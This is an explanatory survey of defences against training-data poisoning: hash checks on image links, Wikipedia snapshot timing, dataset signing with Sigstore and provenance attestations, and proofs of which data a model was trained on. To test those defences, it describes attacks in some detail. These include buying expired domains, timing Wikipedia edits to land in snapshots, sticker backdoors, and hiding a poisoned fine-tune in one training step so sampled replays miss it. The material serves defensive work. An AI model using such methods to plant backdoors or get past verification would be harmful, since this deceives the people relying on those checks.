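The check discards every changed file, including images that a website has only recompressed, resized or replaced with a sharper version. Carlini and colleagues measured the loss on Conceptual Captions 3M, for which they had the original files from 2018. Of the 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original digests. The check would discard the other 1.8 million available images and leave a third of the dataset. Nearly all of the discarded images were probably harmless, since the search for suspicious domains in this dataset found only the speculator's site.

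Documents on the web also change or disappear. *RefinedGAW* (2026) presents a dataset of German academic web pages and PDF files that users have to download from the original addresses. In August 2026 its creators tried to download a sample of 10,000 records in each format. They could still get 36% of the web pages and 40% of the PDFs, and 23% of the PDFs were identical to the archived file. Only 5% of the web pages and 8% of the PDFs yielded exactly the archived text. Most of the identical PDFs therefore yielded different text, presumably because the extraction software had changed. Curators who publish digests should compute them from the original file, since checking digests of the extracted text would reject even more harmless records.

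A perceptual hash reduces the loss because it is a short fingerprint designed to stay the same, or nearly the same, when an image is resized or compressed. A typical program shrinks the picture, removes the colour and records the coarse pattern of light and dark. The COYO-700M dataset includes perceptual hashes. But an attacker can adjust the pixels of a poisoned image until its coarse pattern matches the original's, and Carlini and colleagues conclude that perceptual hashes would not meaningfully prevent their attack. Some backdoors might not need this adjustment. For example, a small yellow sticker in the corner of a penguin photograph barely changes the pattern of light and dark, so a check loose enough to accept compressed images may well accept the altered photograph.

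Downloaders could also accept changed images unless the domain has changed hands, which is the sign Carlini and colleagues used to search for past attacks. On Conceptual Captions 3M, this rule would probably have kept most of the 1.8 million changed images. It would miss an attacker who breaks into a site or owned it from the start, and Carlini and colleagues did not test it as a defence.

Curators who have the right to copy the images can avoid the problem by hosting them. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) keeps its own archive of about 12 million public-domain images because other people can change the content at a link on the open web. Everyone then downloads the same files, so a digest mismatch almost always means that something is wrong.

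### Who publishes digests, and who checks them

After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six of the ten datasets began to offer digests of the image files: the two Conceptual Captions datasets and the four from LAION. Three large datasets released later in 2023 (MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC) did not offer digests.

Publishing digests does little if nobody checks them. FaceScrub and PubFig already had digests but no official download program. Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular download scripts for each dataset and found only one per dataset that could check the digests. The one for PubFig did so only if the user ran a separate script. One version of LAION-5B came with hashes from the start, but they covered the text of the link and caption, which stays the same when someone replaces the image.

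Today's standard tool, img2dataset, does not check files by default either. This free program for downloading images from an index made more than three quarters of the requests to the purchased domains. Carlini and colleagues added an option to it for comparing files with published digests. According to its PyPI page, the program computes a SHA-256 digest of every file by default but compares it with the one in the index only if the user turns that option on. The page describes the option as a way to be "extra safe" and warns that some of the images it drops are still good.

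*DataComp* (2023) introduced CommonPool, an index of 12.8 billion images, with a SHA-256 digest for each image, which the paper calls a "safeguard for data poisoning". But DataComp's instructions tell users to download the images with img2dataset and do not mention checking the digests. The download command that a user quoted in the 2023 discussion thread did not turn checking on. Most copies of CommonPool have therefore probably never been checked against the digests.

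Users who skipped the hash check may still be able to do it later. Because img2dataset saves the digest of each original file before resizing the image, they can compare the saved digests with those in the index without downloading anything again. For LAION-5B, this would work only if they had set img2dataset to compute the same kind of digest that LAION published.

Practice since 2024 has been mixed. Re-LAION-5B (2024), LAION's revised index of 5.5 billion links, relies on the digests from 2023 to exclude images that have been replaced. LAION also compared its digests with lists from child-protection organisations to find and remove links to suspected child abuse images without anyone having to open the links. In May 2026, however, LAION's download page for the English part had no documentation explaining the digests, although users had downloaded files from the page 1,781 times in a month.

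Some small test sets handle this better. *ARCH-B* (2026), a set of questions about pictures of buildings, comes with a digest for each linked image and a program that checks the images against their digests before testing a model. *UMAMI* (2026), a dataset about food choices, provides digests for images that users have to download themselves, and notes that a digest cannot restore a missing file.

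Some text corpora have no easy way to check them, even when curators host them as ordinary files. In *Please provide a list of file hashes*, the user markusheimerl asked for hashes after downloading Dolma, an English corpus of more than a trillion tokens.

The reluctance to check hashes is understandable, because checking is certain to discard some images, while Carlini and colleagues found no real attack. They report that LAION made the digests for LAION-400M optional because many people would rather have an accurate model than a secure one.

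A growing share of the links in these datasets is broken. In May 2023, a DataComp maintainer could still download 94–95% of the 12.8 million images in CommonPool's smallest version. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) reports that 9.8 million of the same 12.8 million images, or 77%, were accessible. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) reports that 76.1% of 372 million DataComp links still worked by April 2026. A team that has lost a quarter of its data to broken links is reluctant to discard more. But as the datasets age, attackers also have more expired domains to buy.

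### Poison that arrives just before a snapshot

A digest check can't detect poison that is already in the curator's copy. Carlini and colleagues show how an attacker could put it there through Wikipedia, which anyone can edit. Volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, and half of the edits they revert last no more than about five minutes. But developers train on snapshots that the Wikimedia Foundation publishes at regular intervals, not on the live site. A false statement that is online when a snapshot is taken stays in that snapshot, even if a volunteer removes it from the article a minute later. Carlini and colleagues call this timed attack frontrunning.

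The timing is fairly easy to predict. The Foundation copies English Wikipedia twice a month, on the 1st and the 20th. Several programs work in parallel through their own ranges of article numbers, and the whole process takes nearly a day. Its start time is public and its speed hardly varies, so an attacker can estimate when it will reach article i from the previous snapshot:

t_i ≈ t_0 + (t_i,prev − t_0,prev),

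where t_0 is the start of the current snapshot, and "prev" marks the same times in the previous one. Snapshots don't record when each article was copied, but the public edit history shows which edits made it in. From this, Carlini and colleagues worked out the earlier copying times to within 27 minutes on average. Their predictions for the next snapshot were mostly within about 30 minutes of those estimates.

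An attacker has to edit before the snapshot copies the page, but not so early that the change is likely to be reverted first. Carlini and colleagues estimate that with the best timing, 6.5% of malicious edits would get in. They combined predicted copying times with 18 months of data on how quickly volunteers revert changes, and made no edits themselves. The estimate is cautious about timing, because it counts an edit only if it precedes the earliest possible copying time and survives until the latest. But it leaves out account bans and limits on editing speed, which would hamper a large campaign.

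At 6.5%, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned articles would need about 3,800 well-timed edits. Graf and colleagues estimated that an attacker posting comments on ordinary web pages would need roughly 190,000 pages. But Wikipedia's volunteers watch for vandalism much more closely than most blog owners do, and they would probably notice thousands of bad edits in one day.

Wikipedia also makes up less of the training data than it used to. It supplied over 75% of the words for BERT, a 2018 language model, but Graf and colleagues put it at 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open corpus. Models for other languages often depend more on Wikipedia. Carlini and colleagues analysed 35 non-English editions and found that 22 were easier to poison than the English one, mainly because smaller editions have more predictable snapshots. The estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%.

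### Changing when the snapshot happens

Carlini and colleagues propose two remedies, both of which make an attacker's edit survive longer before it counts. One is to copy the articles in random order. If the snapshot takes T hours and a bad edit lasts Δ hours on average, the chance that an article's turn comes while the edit is online is about Δ/T, which leaves a share of

1 − Δ/T

of the articles protected. With Δ = 2.5 hours and T = 24 hours, that is about 89.5%.

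The other 10% or so is more than the 6.5% that Carlini and colleagues estimate for an attack on the present system, but the two numbers can't be compared directly as before and after, because the 6.5% is a cautious lower estimate. An attacker can time an edit to within about an hour, and 32% of the edits that volunteers revert last longer than that, so the true success rate today could be closer to a third. In that case, random order would cut the attacker's success by about two thirds. An attacker who uses many accounts to repeat an edit after each reversion would do better.

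The second remedy is to copy the articles, wait, and apply any corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime before releasing the snapshot. If corrections from anyone were accepted, an attacker could use the waiting period to delete good text. Extending the window from five minutes to one day would raise the share of vandalism that volunteers revert in time from 50% to 90%. This seems the better remedy because it delays the release by only a day and does not depend on keeping the timing secret.

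But the 90% figure covers only edits that somebody eventually reverted. It excludes plausible false statements that no reader notices, and waiting a day would not remove them. An attacker can also choose obscure articles or languages with few moderators, where edits get less attention. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out, but the paper does not report any change to the snapshots.

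### Crawls with no trusted first version

The web archive Common Crawl also publishes snapshots, and digests can show that a user's copy matches the archive. But the archive has nothing like the original 2018 image files, which Carlini and colleagues could treat as authentic, and no moderators who would correct a page during a waiting period. Honest pages can also change completely between crawls, so a large change is only weak evidence of poisoning.

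Carlini and colleagues suggest that users could instead rely on agreement between sites, for instance by accepting an image and caption only if the pair appears on many websites. An attacker would then have to poison many sites instead of one. They leave the details to future work and compare the difficulty to that of blockchain consensus, in which participants who don't trust one another must agree on a shared record.

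The idea works only if the sites are independent, and planted comments could undermine that independence. WordPress, a publishing system, runs 85.2% of the pages where Graf and colleagues found comment sections, and they could post comments without logging in on test sites with its default settings. One person with an automated program could therefore make thousands of unrelated blogs seem to agree that a brand of chain oil is the best. Graf and colleagues add that saturating the web may be easier in languages with less online text, where a few sites could look like a consensus.

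A strict rule requiring several sources would also remove much of the data that makes the web useful, such as a photograph of a rare bird captioned by the person who took it, because that data appears on only one site. Widely copied advertising would stay. The rule might suit a narrow set of factual claims better than a whole corpus.

Graf and colleagues propose considering who could have written each part of a page. A pipeline could strip out comments or filter them separately from the main text, and give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. It could also compare successive crawls of the same page and treat newly added comments as riskier. Most new comments are legitimate, so this comparison can only select text for closer inspection. Graf and colleagues did not test how much poison any of these measures would remove.

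## Signatures, provenance records and public logs

A download page often lists a dataset's digest next to the file. Checking the file against the digest catches damaged downloads, but an intruder who can replace the file can usually replace the digest too. The check only helps against tampering if the intruder could not have changed the digest, or if users can tell who published it.

A digital signature lets them tell. The curator generates two linked keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. A program uses the private key to sign the digest of the dataset's manifest, and anyone can check the signature σ with the public key:

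σ = Sign(private key, digest)

Verify(public key, digest, σ) = valid or invalid

Without the curator's private key, an intruder cannot feasibly produce a valid signature for a new digest. If the intruder replaces the dataset, the digest and the signature, the new signature will fail a check against the curator's public key.

The user therefore needs the right public key, and an attacker can replace a key on the download page as easily as a digest. The usual solution is a certificate, a signed statement that a key belongs to a named person or company. It comes from a certificate authority, an organisation the user already trusts.

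*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends treating every signed statement as a claim by its signer. Claims about a file's digest, its origin or its test scores all end with the words "as attested by identity A". Users first decide whether they trust A and then check the signature. If A turns out to have lied, they can stop trusting A's other claims.

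*Asserting claims* (Cope, 2026) describes how SFO Museum signs the embeddings it publishes, which are long lists of numbers that represent items such as pictures or texts. Nobody can tell by looking at an embedding whether someone has altered it, so the museum gives users a signature to check.

### Signing and checking a dataset with Sigstore

A private key is hard to keep secret for years, and anyone who finds a leaked one can sign files in the owner's name. Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software, avoids long-lived keys by tying each signature to a login. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how this works for models, and Gan and Ghodsi use the same format for datasets. Suppose the curator of a bird dataset wants to publish version 3 under the address curator@birds.example.

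1. The signing program hashes the files and writes the digests into an in-toto statement. This is a standard record that lists files with their digests and makes a claim about them.
2. The curator logs in through an identity provider, such as Google or GitHub, which returns a signed token confirming the address.
3. The program generates a new pair of keys. Sigstore's certificate authority checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the public key to the address for a few minutes.
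4. The program signs the statement and puts the statement and signature in an envelope, a file format that keeps a signature together with the exact bytes it covers.
5. The program sends the signature and certificate to a transparency log, a public record that only allows additions. The log returns a proof that it contains the entry.
6. The program deletes the private key and saves the envelope, the certificate and the proof in one file, called a bundle, next to the dataset.

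An automated pipeline can do the same with an identity of its own.

To check the dataset, a user tells the program whose signature to expect, giving both the address and the identity provider. The program confirms that Sigstore's authority issued the certificate to that identity and that the signature fits the statement. It also checks the log's proof and confirms that the entry dates from the minutes when the certificate was valid. Finally, it rehashes the files and compares them with the signed list. The signature can still be verified long after the certificate expired, because the log entry shows that the curator signed while it was valid.

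Signatures add very little time to hashing. Gan and Ghodsi needed about 9 milliseconds to sign a statement containing a single digest, and 128 milliseconds to verify the signatures of 128 data providers.

### Linking the steps of a pipeline

A signature on the finished dataset does not protect against changes made before signing. Several programs rewrite the text between collection and training, and an intruder could change it between any two of them. To cover these gaps, each step can produce an attestation, a signed statement that contains the digests of what the step read, the code it ran and what it wrote.

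The table shows four attestations for a small text corpus, with the digests shortened to four characters. Each data digest is either a Merkle root or the digest of a manifest, so it covers all the documents at that stage. The final step saves the tokens in files called shards, which the loader reads during training.

| Step | Data read | Code and settings | Data written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Web pages | Crawler 5d20 | Raw text 7c1e |
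| Deduplication | 7c1e | Script 18fb | Unique text 92b0 |
| Filtering | 92b0 | Script a3c7, quality classifier 60e9 | Filtered text e5d4 |
| Tokenisation | e5d4 | Script 77d2, vocabulary 0b4f | Token shards 3fa8 |

A verifier works backwards from the shards on disk. Their digest is 3fa8, so the verifier looks for an attestation with that output and checks who signed it. That attestation's input is e5d4, which must be the output of another attestation from a trusted signer, and so on back to the raw text.

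Suppose an intruder adds 250 poisoned documents to the filtered text just before tokenisation. The text's digest is now c811, which the tokeniser's attestation correctly lists as its input. No earlier step produced text with that digest, so the check fails, and the team knows that the change happened between filtering and tokenisation.

If the intruder instead edits the filter script to keep any page praising a certain chain oil, the data digests still match from one step to the next, because the tokeniser read the text that the altered filter wrote. Only the script's digest has changed, and the verifier must compare it with a list of approved versions to notice. If the filter also reads a list of blocked websites that its attestation leaves out, the intruder can edit that list without changing any recorded code or settings.

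If someone later finds a planted comment in the raw text, the team can use the attestations to identify every dataset built from that text.

All of this assumes that the attestations are true. If the filter script writes its own attestation, an intruder who controls the script can make it record the wrong input. Under SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a specification for software builds, the build platform has controls against tampering and signs a record of all the inputs itself (Google, 2023). A data team could similarly have the service that runs its pipeline sign the attestations, with a key that the scripts can't access.

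Attestations are only useful if something acts on them. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose a gate that checks the evidence for each dataset or model, then admits it to a trusted environment, quarantines it or blocks it. If evidence is missing, the gate quarantines the item for a person to review. The gate is still a design, and they have not yet measured how many attacks it catches or how many harmless items it holds up. Showing that a training run used the approved shards is a separate and harder problem.

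Much of this design dates from 2021, when Stokes, England and Kane of Microsoft proposed VAMP in *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*. They adapted it from an earlier Microsoft system for tracing photographs and videos to their publishers. The creator of a dataset signs a manifest that covers both data and labels. Anyone who derives something from the dataset, such as an uncompressed copy or a trained model, signs a "transformation manifest" that points to the manifests of its sources. A user can follow these pointers from a model to its original data.

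Stokes and colleagues also address a practical problem with checking data during training. Engineers often don't know the best batch size until they have tried several, so if the manifest holds one hash per batch, the creator has to compute a separate set of hashes for every possible size. The researchers expect most teams to avoid this by checking the whole dataset once before training.

VAMP is meant to prevent poisoning, whereas statistical detection misses some poison and flags some harmless data. The claim of prevention holds only for the attacks VAMP was designed to address, in which an insider or someone on the network alters a dataset after its creator has signed it.

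### Different versions for different users

A dishonest curator, or an intruder using the curator's account, could sign two different copies of a dataset as version 3, then give one company the poisoned copy and everyone else the clean one. Each copy would have a valid signature and match its own digest. Neither the company nor an outside auditor would see anything wrong, because each would have only one copy.

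A transparency log exposes this if users refuse any dataset without an entry in the log. The attacker then has to log both versions, and anyone who searches for the curator's entries will find two digests for version 3. The company may still train on the poisoned version before anyone looks, but the log keeps permanent public evidence tied to the curator's identity, which should deter a curator with a reputation to lose.

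The log also helps honest curators discover that someone else is signing in their name. A rogue insider can still release models as if the company had signed them, although Sigstore says the log prevents this. The log only lets the company find out, provided someone watches for entries under the company's name and knows which ones to expect.

Users also need to be able to detect any rewriting of the log. Its entries are the leaves of a Merkle tree, in order of arrival, and the log's operator regularly signs the current root. Anyone who kept yesterday's root can ask for a consistency proof, a short list of digests showing that today's tree starts with the same entries as yesterday's, in the same order. The operator could not produce this proof after changing or removing any of those entries.

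The operator could still cheat by keeping two logs and showing the company only one. To make this harder, independent organisations called witnesses can check each new root against the last one they saw and sign it only if the two are consistent. Users then accept only roots that enough witnesses have signed.

VAMP uses a ledger for much the same purpose. Stokes and colleagues point out that a ledger also preserves the order in which people published things. The date in an ordinary signature comes from the signer's own clock, which an attacker can set to any time.

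NSA's guidance on data security also recommends a signed, append-only ledger of changes, so that no single party can manipulate data unnoticed. If a team permanently crops or resizes an image, for instance, it should store the result as a new entry and document the change. The guidance acknowledges that organisations sometimes need to delete old data. If the log contains only digests, the team can delete the data and leave the log intact.

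### Content Credentials

Attestations usually describe whole datasets, but a signed record can also be attached to a single photograph or video. Content Credentials are signed metadata that record a media file's origin, the tools used to make it and its edit history. NSA's guidance recommends them for tracking the provenance of media and other data.

A curator can use provenance credentials to choose sources, for example by accepting photographs only from known news agencies or excluding pictures whose credentials show that an image generator made them. But rejecting every file without credentials would discard a great deal of ordinary web data.

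As the guidance warns, such metadata cannot establish whether content is true. It may also do little to prevent poisoning, as the penguin backdoor shows. An attacker can put a yellow sticker on the glass of a penguin enclosure and photograph the penguin behind it. The credentials will correctly record a real camera, a real date and no editing, but a model trained on the picture will still learn that the sticker means "penguin". Credentials on the image also don't cover a label that someone adds to the dataset later.

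### How far dataset signing has got

Companies have begun to sign models routinely. In June 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published a common signing format, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) describe in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. One signature covers a list of files and their digests, and signers can use Sigstore, company certificates or plain keys. According to CoSAI, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment in which Kaggle, Google's hub for models and datasets, automatically signed each uploaded model with the uploader's identity.

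Most of this is still only planned for datasets. The OpenSSF format can include datasets in its list of files, but Google (2025) called extending the approach to datasets a future goal. In September 2025, CoSAI wrote that the same methods would work for datasets once the software was ready. Sigstore's signing program, *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), was released that October and is labeled "alpha". Because the program hashes files without interpreting them, it should already work on a folder of data. SFO Museum's embeddings show that a small publisher can sign its data without waiting for the hubs.

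Many hub pages describe how people made a model and what data they used. Gan and Ghodsi note that these pages may also list a checksum for each file, but that readers have no sure way to verify the information. Standard formats for listing a product's components, such as SPDX and CycloneDX, now have versions for AI. These make the descriptions easier for programs to read, but no more reliable unless someone signs the descriptions and ties them to digests. Tan and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that developers rarely do this for claims about training data and code.

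*Datasig* (2025), from the security company Trail of Bits, reports that most organisations cannot say which data they used to train a given model. Such organisations have to start by keeping manifests, because they have no record to sign yet.

### Valid signatures on bad data

An attacker who uploads a poisoned dataset to a hub can sign it with their own account, and the signature will be valid. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, point out that a dishonest publisher of compressed models can likewise sign a backdoored copy. Signing helps only if users have a rule about whose data they accept, and even a trusted curator may have unknowingly signed poisoned data.

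An attacker with a stolen key can sign as someone users already trust. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, intruders inserted malicious code while SolarWinds was building its software, and the company then signed the result with its own key. CoSAI incorrectly cites this attack as an example of a leaked signing key. In a similar attack on a dataset, an intruder would change the filtered text before the curator signs it. Protecting the key would not help, but signing the output of each earlier step might.

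Sigstore's short-lived keys reduce the damage from a leak, since a copied key is useless after a few minutes. But an attacker who can log in as the curator, or change the automated workflow that signs releases, can get a new certificate at any time. The log records when this happened, which at least helps the curator work out which releases to withdraw.

Signatures also give no protection when nobody checks them, as often happens with the digests of web datasets. A program that checks signatures has to compare the signer with the exact identity that the user expects. If it accepts any valid signature, an attacker can get past it by signing with an account called "birds-official". In the Kaggle experiment, the hub checked the signature and displayed the result. This is convenient, but a user who relies on the display has no protection if an intruder controls the hub. CoSAI recommends that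 users check the signature themselves right after downloading and, ideally, again just before use.

The last weakness is that two files can both be signed without any proof that one was made from the other. Liu and Tsai studied this in quantised models, which are compressed copies that can run on ordinary computers. The original developer signs the full model, but someone else usually makes the compressed copy, and no signature links the two. An outsider could confirm the link by repeating the compression and comparing digests. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded collections of such models and found that none recorded the computing environment needed to do this reliably.

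They then tried to repeat the compression for four collections that published their other inputs. The published information alone did not reproduce any of the main files, mainly because it omitted a compiler setting and, for some models, the exact compression recipe. After they supplied these details, seven of eight files came out identical bit for bit on standard PC processors.

Data pipelines could benefit from the same kind of check. Removing exact duplicates should give the same result every time if the attestation records the code, its settings and the order of the documents. Anyone with the raw text could then repeat the step without trusting the person who signed the attestation. Filtering with a neural network is harder to reproduce, because tiny differences in arithmetic between machines could push a borderline document over the threshold and change the digest of the whole output.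 Saving each document's score would let a verifier check whether the two results differ only in borderline cases.

### How long a signature remains good evidence

A signature stops being evidence once other people can forge it. Gan and Ghodsi sign with ECDSA, a widely used method that a large quantum computer could break. Because of this risk, the NSA asks for quantum-resistant signatures in its 2025 guidance. In *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (October 2026), Moody, Perlner and colleagues set out the older US standards that organisations need to stop using and the new ones that should replace them.

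Several announcements soon made the change more urgent. On 30 November, a panel of cryptographers published CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The findings include a new quantum attack on the type of mathematics behind ML-DSA, one of the new US signature standards. Against ML-DSA itself, the attack needs vastly more computation than older attacks, which are already far from feasible. CIRG expects the attack to improve but recommends continuing the move to the new standards. It also advises organisations to combine methods based on different mathematics and to design systems that let them replace any one method quickly.

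On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that they had separately found the weaknesses behind the US agencies' warning. They said the weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice results and do not affect the US post-quantum standards. Both companies plan to finish moving their systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027. Three days earlier, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), they and six other large technology companies had backed the US government's call for a faster switch.

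Curators can easily switch datasets to a new signature method. Each release needs only one signature, on a short manifest digest, so even a post-quantum signature of several kilobytes makes no practical difference. Old releases need more care, because once people can forge signatures made with the old method, a genuine signature from 2025 can't be told apart from a new forgery. A transparency log entry would still show that the signature existed before the break, provided that the hash function is still secure and independent witnesses kept the log's old roots. Curators without such entries should check their old manifests and sign them again with a new method while the old signatures still count as evidence.

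## Proving which data a model was trained on

Suppose a museum pays a contractor to train a model to identify birds using version 3 of a signed dataset. The museum can verify the signature and rehash every photograph, but the contractor delivers only the trained model's parameters (weights). The museum cannot tell from the signature whether the contractor trained the model on this dataset, used all of it, or added other data.

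To defend against poisoning, it matters most to prove that the training run used no data outside the declared dataset. The contractor can train on every photograph in version 3, add a few hundred pictures of penguins with yellow stickers, and truthfully say that the run used all of version 3. Replacing records also brings in outside data. Leaving records out can do harm too, for example if they are the clean examples that would have weakened a backdoor, but it gives the attacker far less control over what the model learns.

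A company that trains its own models has the same problem if an employee can change the loader. A signed training log does not solve it because anyone who controls the program can make it record the wrong inputs, as with attestations of earlier pipeline steps. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their hash-chained training ledger protects the records but does not prove that the training computation was correct.

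### Re-running parts of the training

The museum can't rely on repeating the training and comparing the weights because, as Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues explain in *SciCheck* (2026), two honest runs that start from different random weights end with different, equally valid weights. But repeating a few dozen steps from the same saved starting point gives nearly the same weights each time.

In 2021, Jia and colleagues built a scheme called proof-of-learning. The trainer regularly saves checkpoints and logs which data the run used between them. The verifier picks some stretches of the log, loads the checkpoint at the start of each, trains on the logged data and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The verifier has to see the data, the training code and the chosen checkpoints, but needs to trust only their own computer.

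Later attacks forged logs that passed this check, using less computation than honest training takes. This is dangerous because someone with a backdoored model could try to forge a log that makes the model appear to have been trained on clean data.

Nguyen and colleagues make forgery harder by fixing the log before anyone knows which parts the verifier will check. The trainer first posts a blueprint that names the dataset, the model design and the training settings. After each epoch (one pass through the data), the trainer publishes a Merkle root of that epoch's checkpoints. The verifier draws ten segments of 50 steps at random and re-runs them on the blueprint's data. If a segment starts at weights w, the trainer says it ended at w′, and the re-run ends at ŵ, the error is

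e = ‖ŵ − w′‖ / ‖ŵ − w‖,

which is the gap between the two end points as a share of the distance the weights moved. The verifier rejects the run if any error reaches a tolerance δ, which they set by re-running segments of a reference run of their own.

The researchers tested these checks on three types of small network with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters, but did not build the public ledger that would hold the roots. The system rejected every run in which the trainer had corrupted 10%, 30% or 50% of the training examples. At those rates, practically every batch of 128 examples contains some poison, so any segment the verifier draws will fail. A backdoor may need far fewer poisoned examples. If the trainer tampers with a single segment, ten draws have only a 1.5–12% chance of catching it, depending on the length of the run.

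Small differences in GPU arithmetic could also let poisoning go undetected. In some tests on one image classifier, honest re-runs varied enough to raise δ to as much as 0.84. A few poisoned examples in a segment could well move the end point by less than that.

The protocol also doesn't yet check that the segments form one continuous run ending at the delivered model, so a contractor could log a clean run and deliver the weights of a poisoned one. Nguyen and colleagues point out that comparing the digests of neighbouring end points would fix this. Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as one retraining, mostly because of the verifier's reference run. Re-running the ten segments took less than 1.5 seconds.

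### Checking that behaviour fits the claimed data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a test in 2023 that requires less computation. A language model briefly overfits to text it has just been trained on, so it predicts that text better than similar text it has not seen. A verifier who has the checkpoints and the claimed order of the data can look for this effect at each point in the run. If the effect is missing, the model probably was not trained on the claimed data at that point.

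The test is useful for the first two claims but weak on the third. Liu and Sharma point out in *Training Witnesses* (2026) that a run can show the right overfitting for every declared document and still include undeclared poison. In their experiments, the method did not reliably detect added data. The verifier can only test documents they have, and an attacker won't supply the poisoned ones.

### Recording every step and replaying a few

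Liu and Sharma built a system, also called Training Witnesses, that is meant to show both the data a training run read and the data it did not. For every training step, it records a fingerprint of the weights before and after, a hash of the optimiser's state (the running averages that guide later updates) and hashes of the batch. Each record is signed and contains the hash of the previous one, so later removing or inserting a step breaks the chain. The system derives a random number from a step's fingerprints only after writing them, and uses that number to decide whether to replay the step. In the main tests, it replayed 1% of steps.

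The system makes the fingerprint by multiplying each weight matrix by a fixed random matrix with few columns and hashing the result. This is fast enough to do at every training step. A change that leaves the fingerprint the same has to alter many weights.

The batch hashes cover every stretch of a fixed number of tokens. Anyone who has a text at least that long can compute its hashes and search the record for them. If the record is accurate, the search shows whether the training run used the text. A verifier with the whole declared dataset could also look for hashes in the record that match nothing in that dataset. The search finds only exact matches, so a reworded version of a planted comment would need its own search.

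Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. Training the largest model, which was split across two GPUs, took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. The overhead was lowest in multi-GPU runs, where much of the extra copying can happen while the GPUs exchange data.

The verifier needs the record, the starting weights and the final weights, but not the training data. The replays run on the trainer's own machine, so the verifier also has to trust the sealed program that selects and runs them. The security proof assumes a cryptographically secure way of attesting to this program. The tested version instead uses deliberately obscured code and assumes that the trainer cannot copy or alter it unnoticed. That may be enough for a public leaderboard of research models, which is how Liu and Sharma use it, but it is a weaker basis for trusting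 a contractor who controls the machine and has a strong reason to cheat.

### The cost of catching one altered step

If a trainer alters one step in a run of 100,000 and the system replays each step with probability p, the system misses the change with probability 1 − p. When p is 1%, it misses the change 99 times out of 100. If the trainer alters a steps, the chance of missing all of them is (1 − p)^a, much as in a spot check of stored records.

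| Altered steps | Chance of missing all, with 1% replayed | Replays needed for 95% detection | Replays needed for 99% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 95,000 | 99,000 |
| 10 | 90% | 25,900 | 36,900 |
| 100 | 37% | 3,000 | 4,500 |
| 250 | 8% | 1,200 | 1,800 |

Sampling takes little compute when the attacker has to alter many steps. If only one step is altered, raising the chance of detection by one percentage point requires another 1,000 replays, and near-certain detection requires repeating nearly the whole run.

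The attacker, however, chooses how many steps to alter. In Liu and Sharma's threat model, the trainer may compute anything between a step's two fingerprints, so a single step could hide a complete fine-tuning run on poisoned examples. In the GPT-3.5-turbo experiment described earlier, 50 to 90 such examples were enough. The hashes in the record don't show how far the weights moved, so one unusually large update would not stand out.

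Liu and Sharma report that the system almost always detects inserted, removed or substituted data in amounts that earlier studies found effective, but their tests spread the changes evenly over the run. Replaying 1% of steps has a 92% chance of catching at least one of 250 poisoned documents if each is in a different step, but only a 1% chance if they are all in the same step. Nobody has shown that a backdoor planted in a single step early in a long pretraining run would survive, but an attacker could choose one of the last steps instead.

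Liu and Sharma also argue that an attacker who keeps retrying would need about 100 full training runs to get one past the checks. That estimate would be roughly right for an attacker who alters 460 steps, but one who alters a single step will usually succeed the first time.

The proved guarantee is weaker still if the attacker finds a change to the weights that leaves both the fingerprint and the optimiser's state the same. A replay would then depend on comparing a single randomly chosen parameter, and the chance of detection per altered step could fall to

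p · G/|Θ|,

where |Θ| is the number of parameters and G is the smallest number the attacker must change to preserve the fingerprint. For a model with billions of parameters, this could be close to zero. Liu and Sharma tried to find such changes by optimisation on a 100-million-parameter model, and the fingerprint still detected every attempt they report. This is reassuring evidence, though it covers only the search methods they tried.

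### Proving every step without revealing the data

A method that covers every step avoids the sampling problem. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a computation followed certain rules without revealing the private inputs. *zkDL* (2023) introduced what it describes as the first such proof for deep learning training.

The version closest to what a defender against poisoning needs comes from Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*. Before training, the trainer publishes a Merkle root of the dataset, a digest of the starting weights and a digest of the declared training program. Each leaf of the tree covers an example, its label and metadata such as its source. For every step, the trainer then proves that:

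1. each example in the batch is in the tree;
2. the weight update follows from that batch and the declared program, within a stated rounding tolerance;
3. the step starts from the weights with which the previous step ended.

Software combines the step proofs into one. An undeclared example cannot affect the weights, because an update that depended on it would fail the second check. The verifier needs the three digests, the final weights and the proof, but not the data. The verifier also has to trust the cryptography and the software that turns the training program into a provable form.

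The proof can also show that the run used the whole dataset if a public random seed determines the batches, because the verifier can then recompute the selection and check that no examples are missing. In a private mode, the proof hides which examples the run used and enforces only upper limits, such as at most 5% medical examples per epoch, so it cannot show that the run used every example.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reviews techniques that can keep the proof short. Training consists largely of matrix multiplication, and each entry of a matrix product is a long sum. The sumcheck protocol checks such a sum in rounds, each of which uses a random challenge from the verifier to halve the number of remaining terms. A sum of 2^n terms therefore takes n rounds, or about 30 for a billion terms. A trainer who gave a false total would almost certainly fail one of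 the checks. For functions that are awkward to write as sums and products, the trainer proves that each input-output pair appears in a table of correct pairs.

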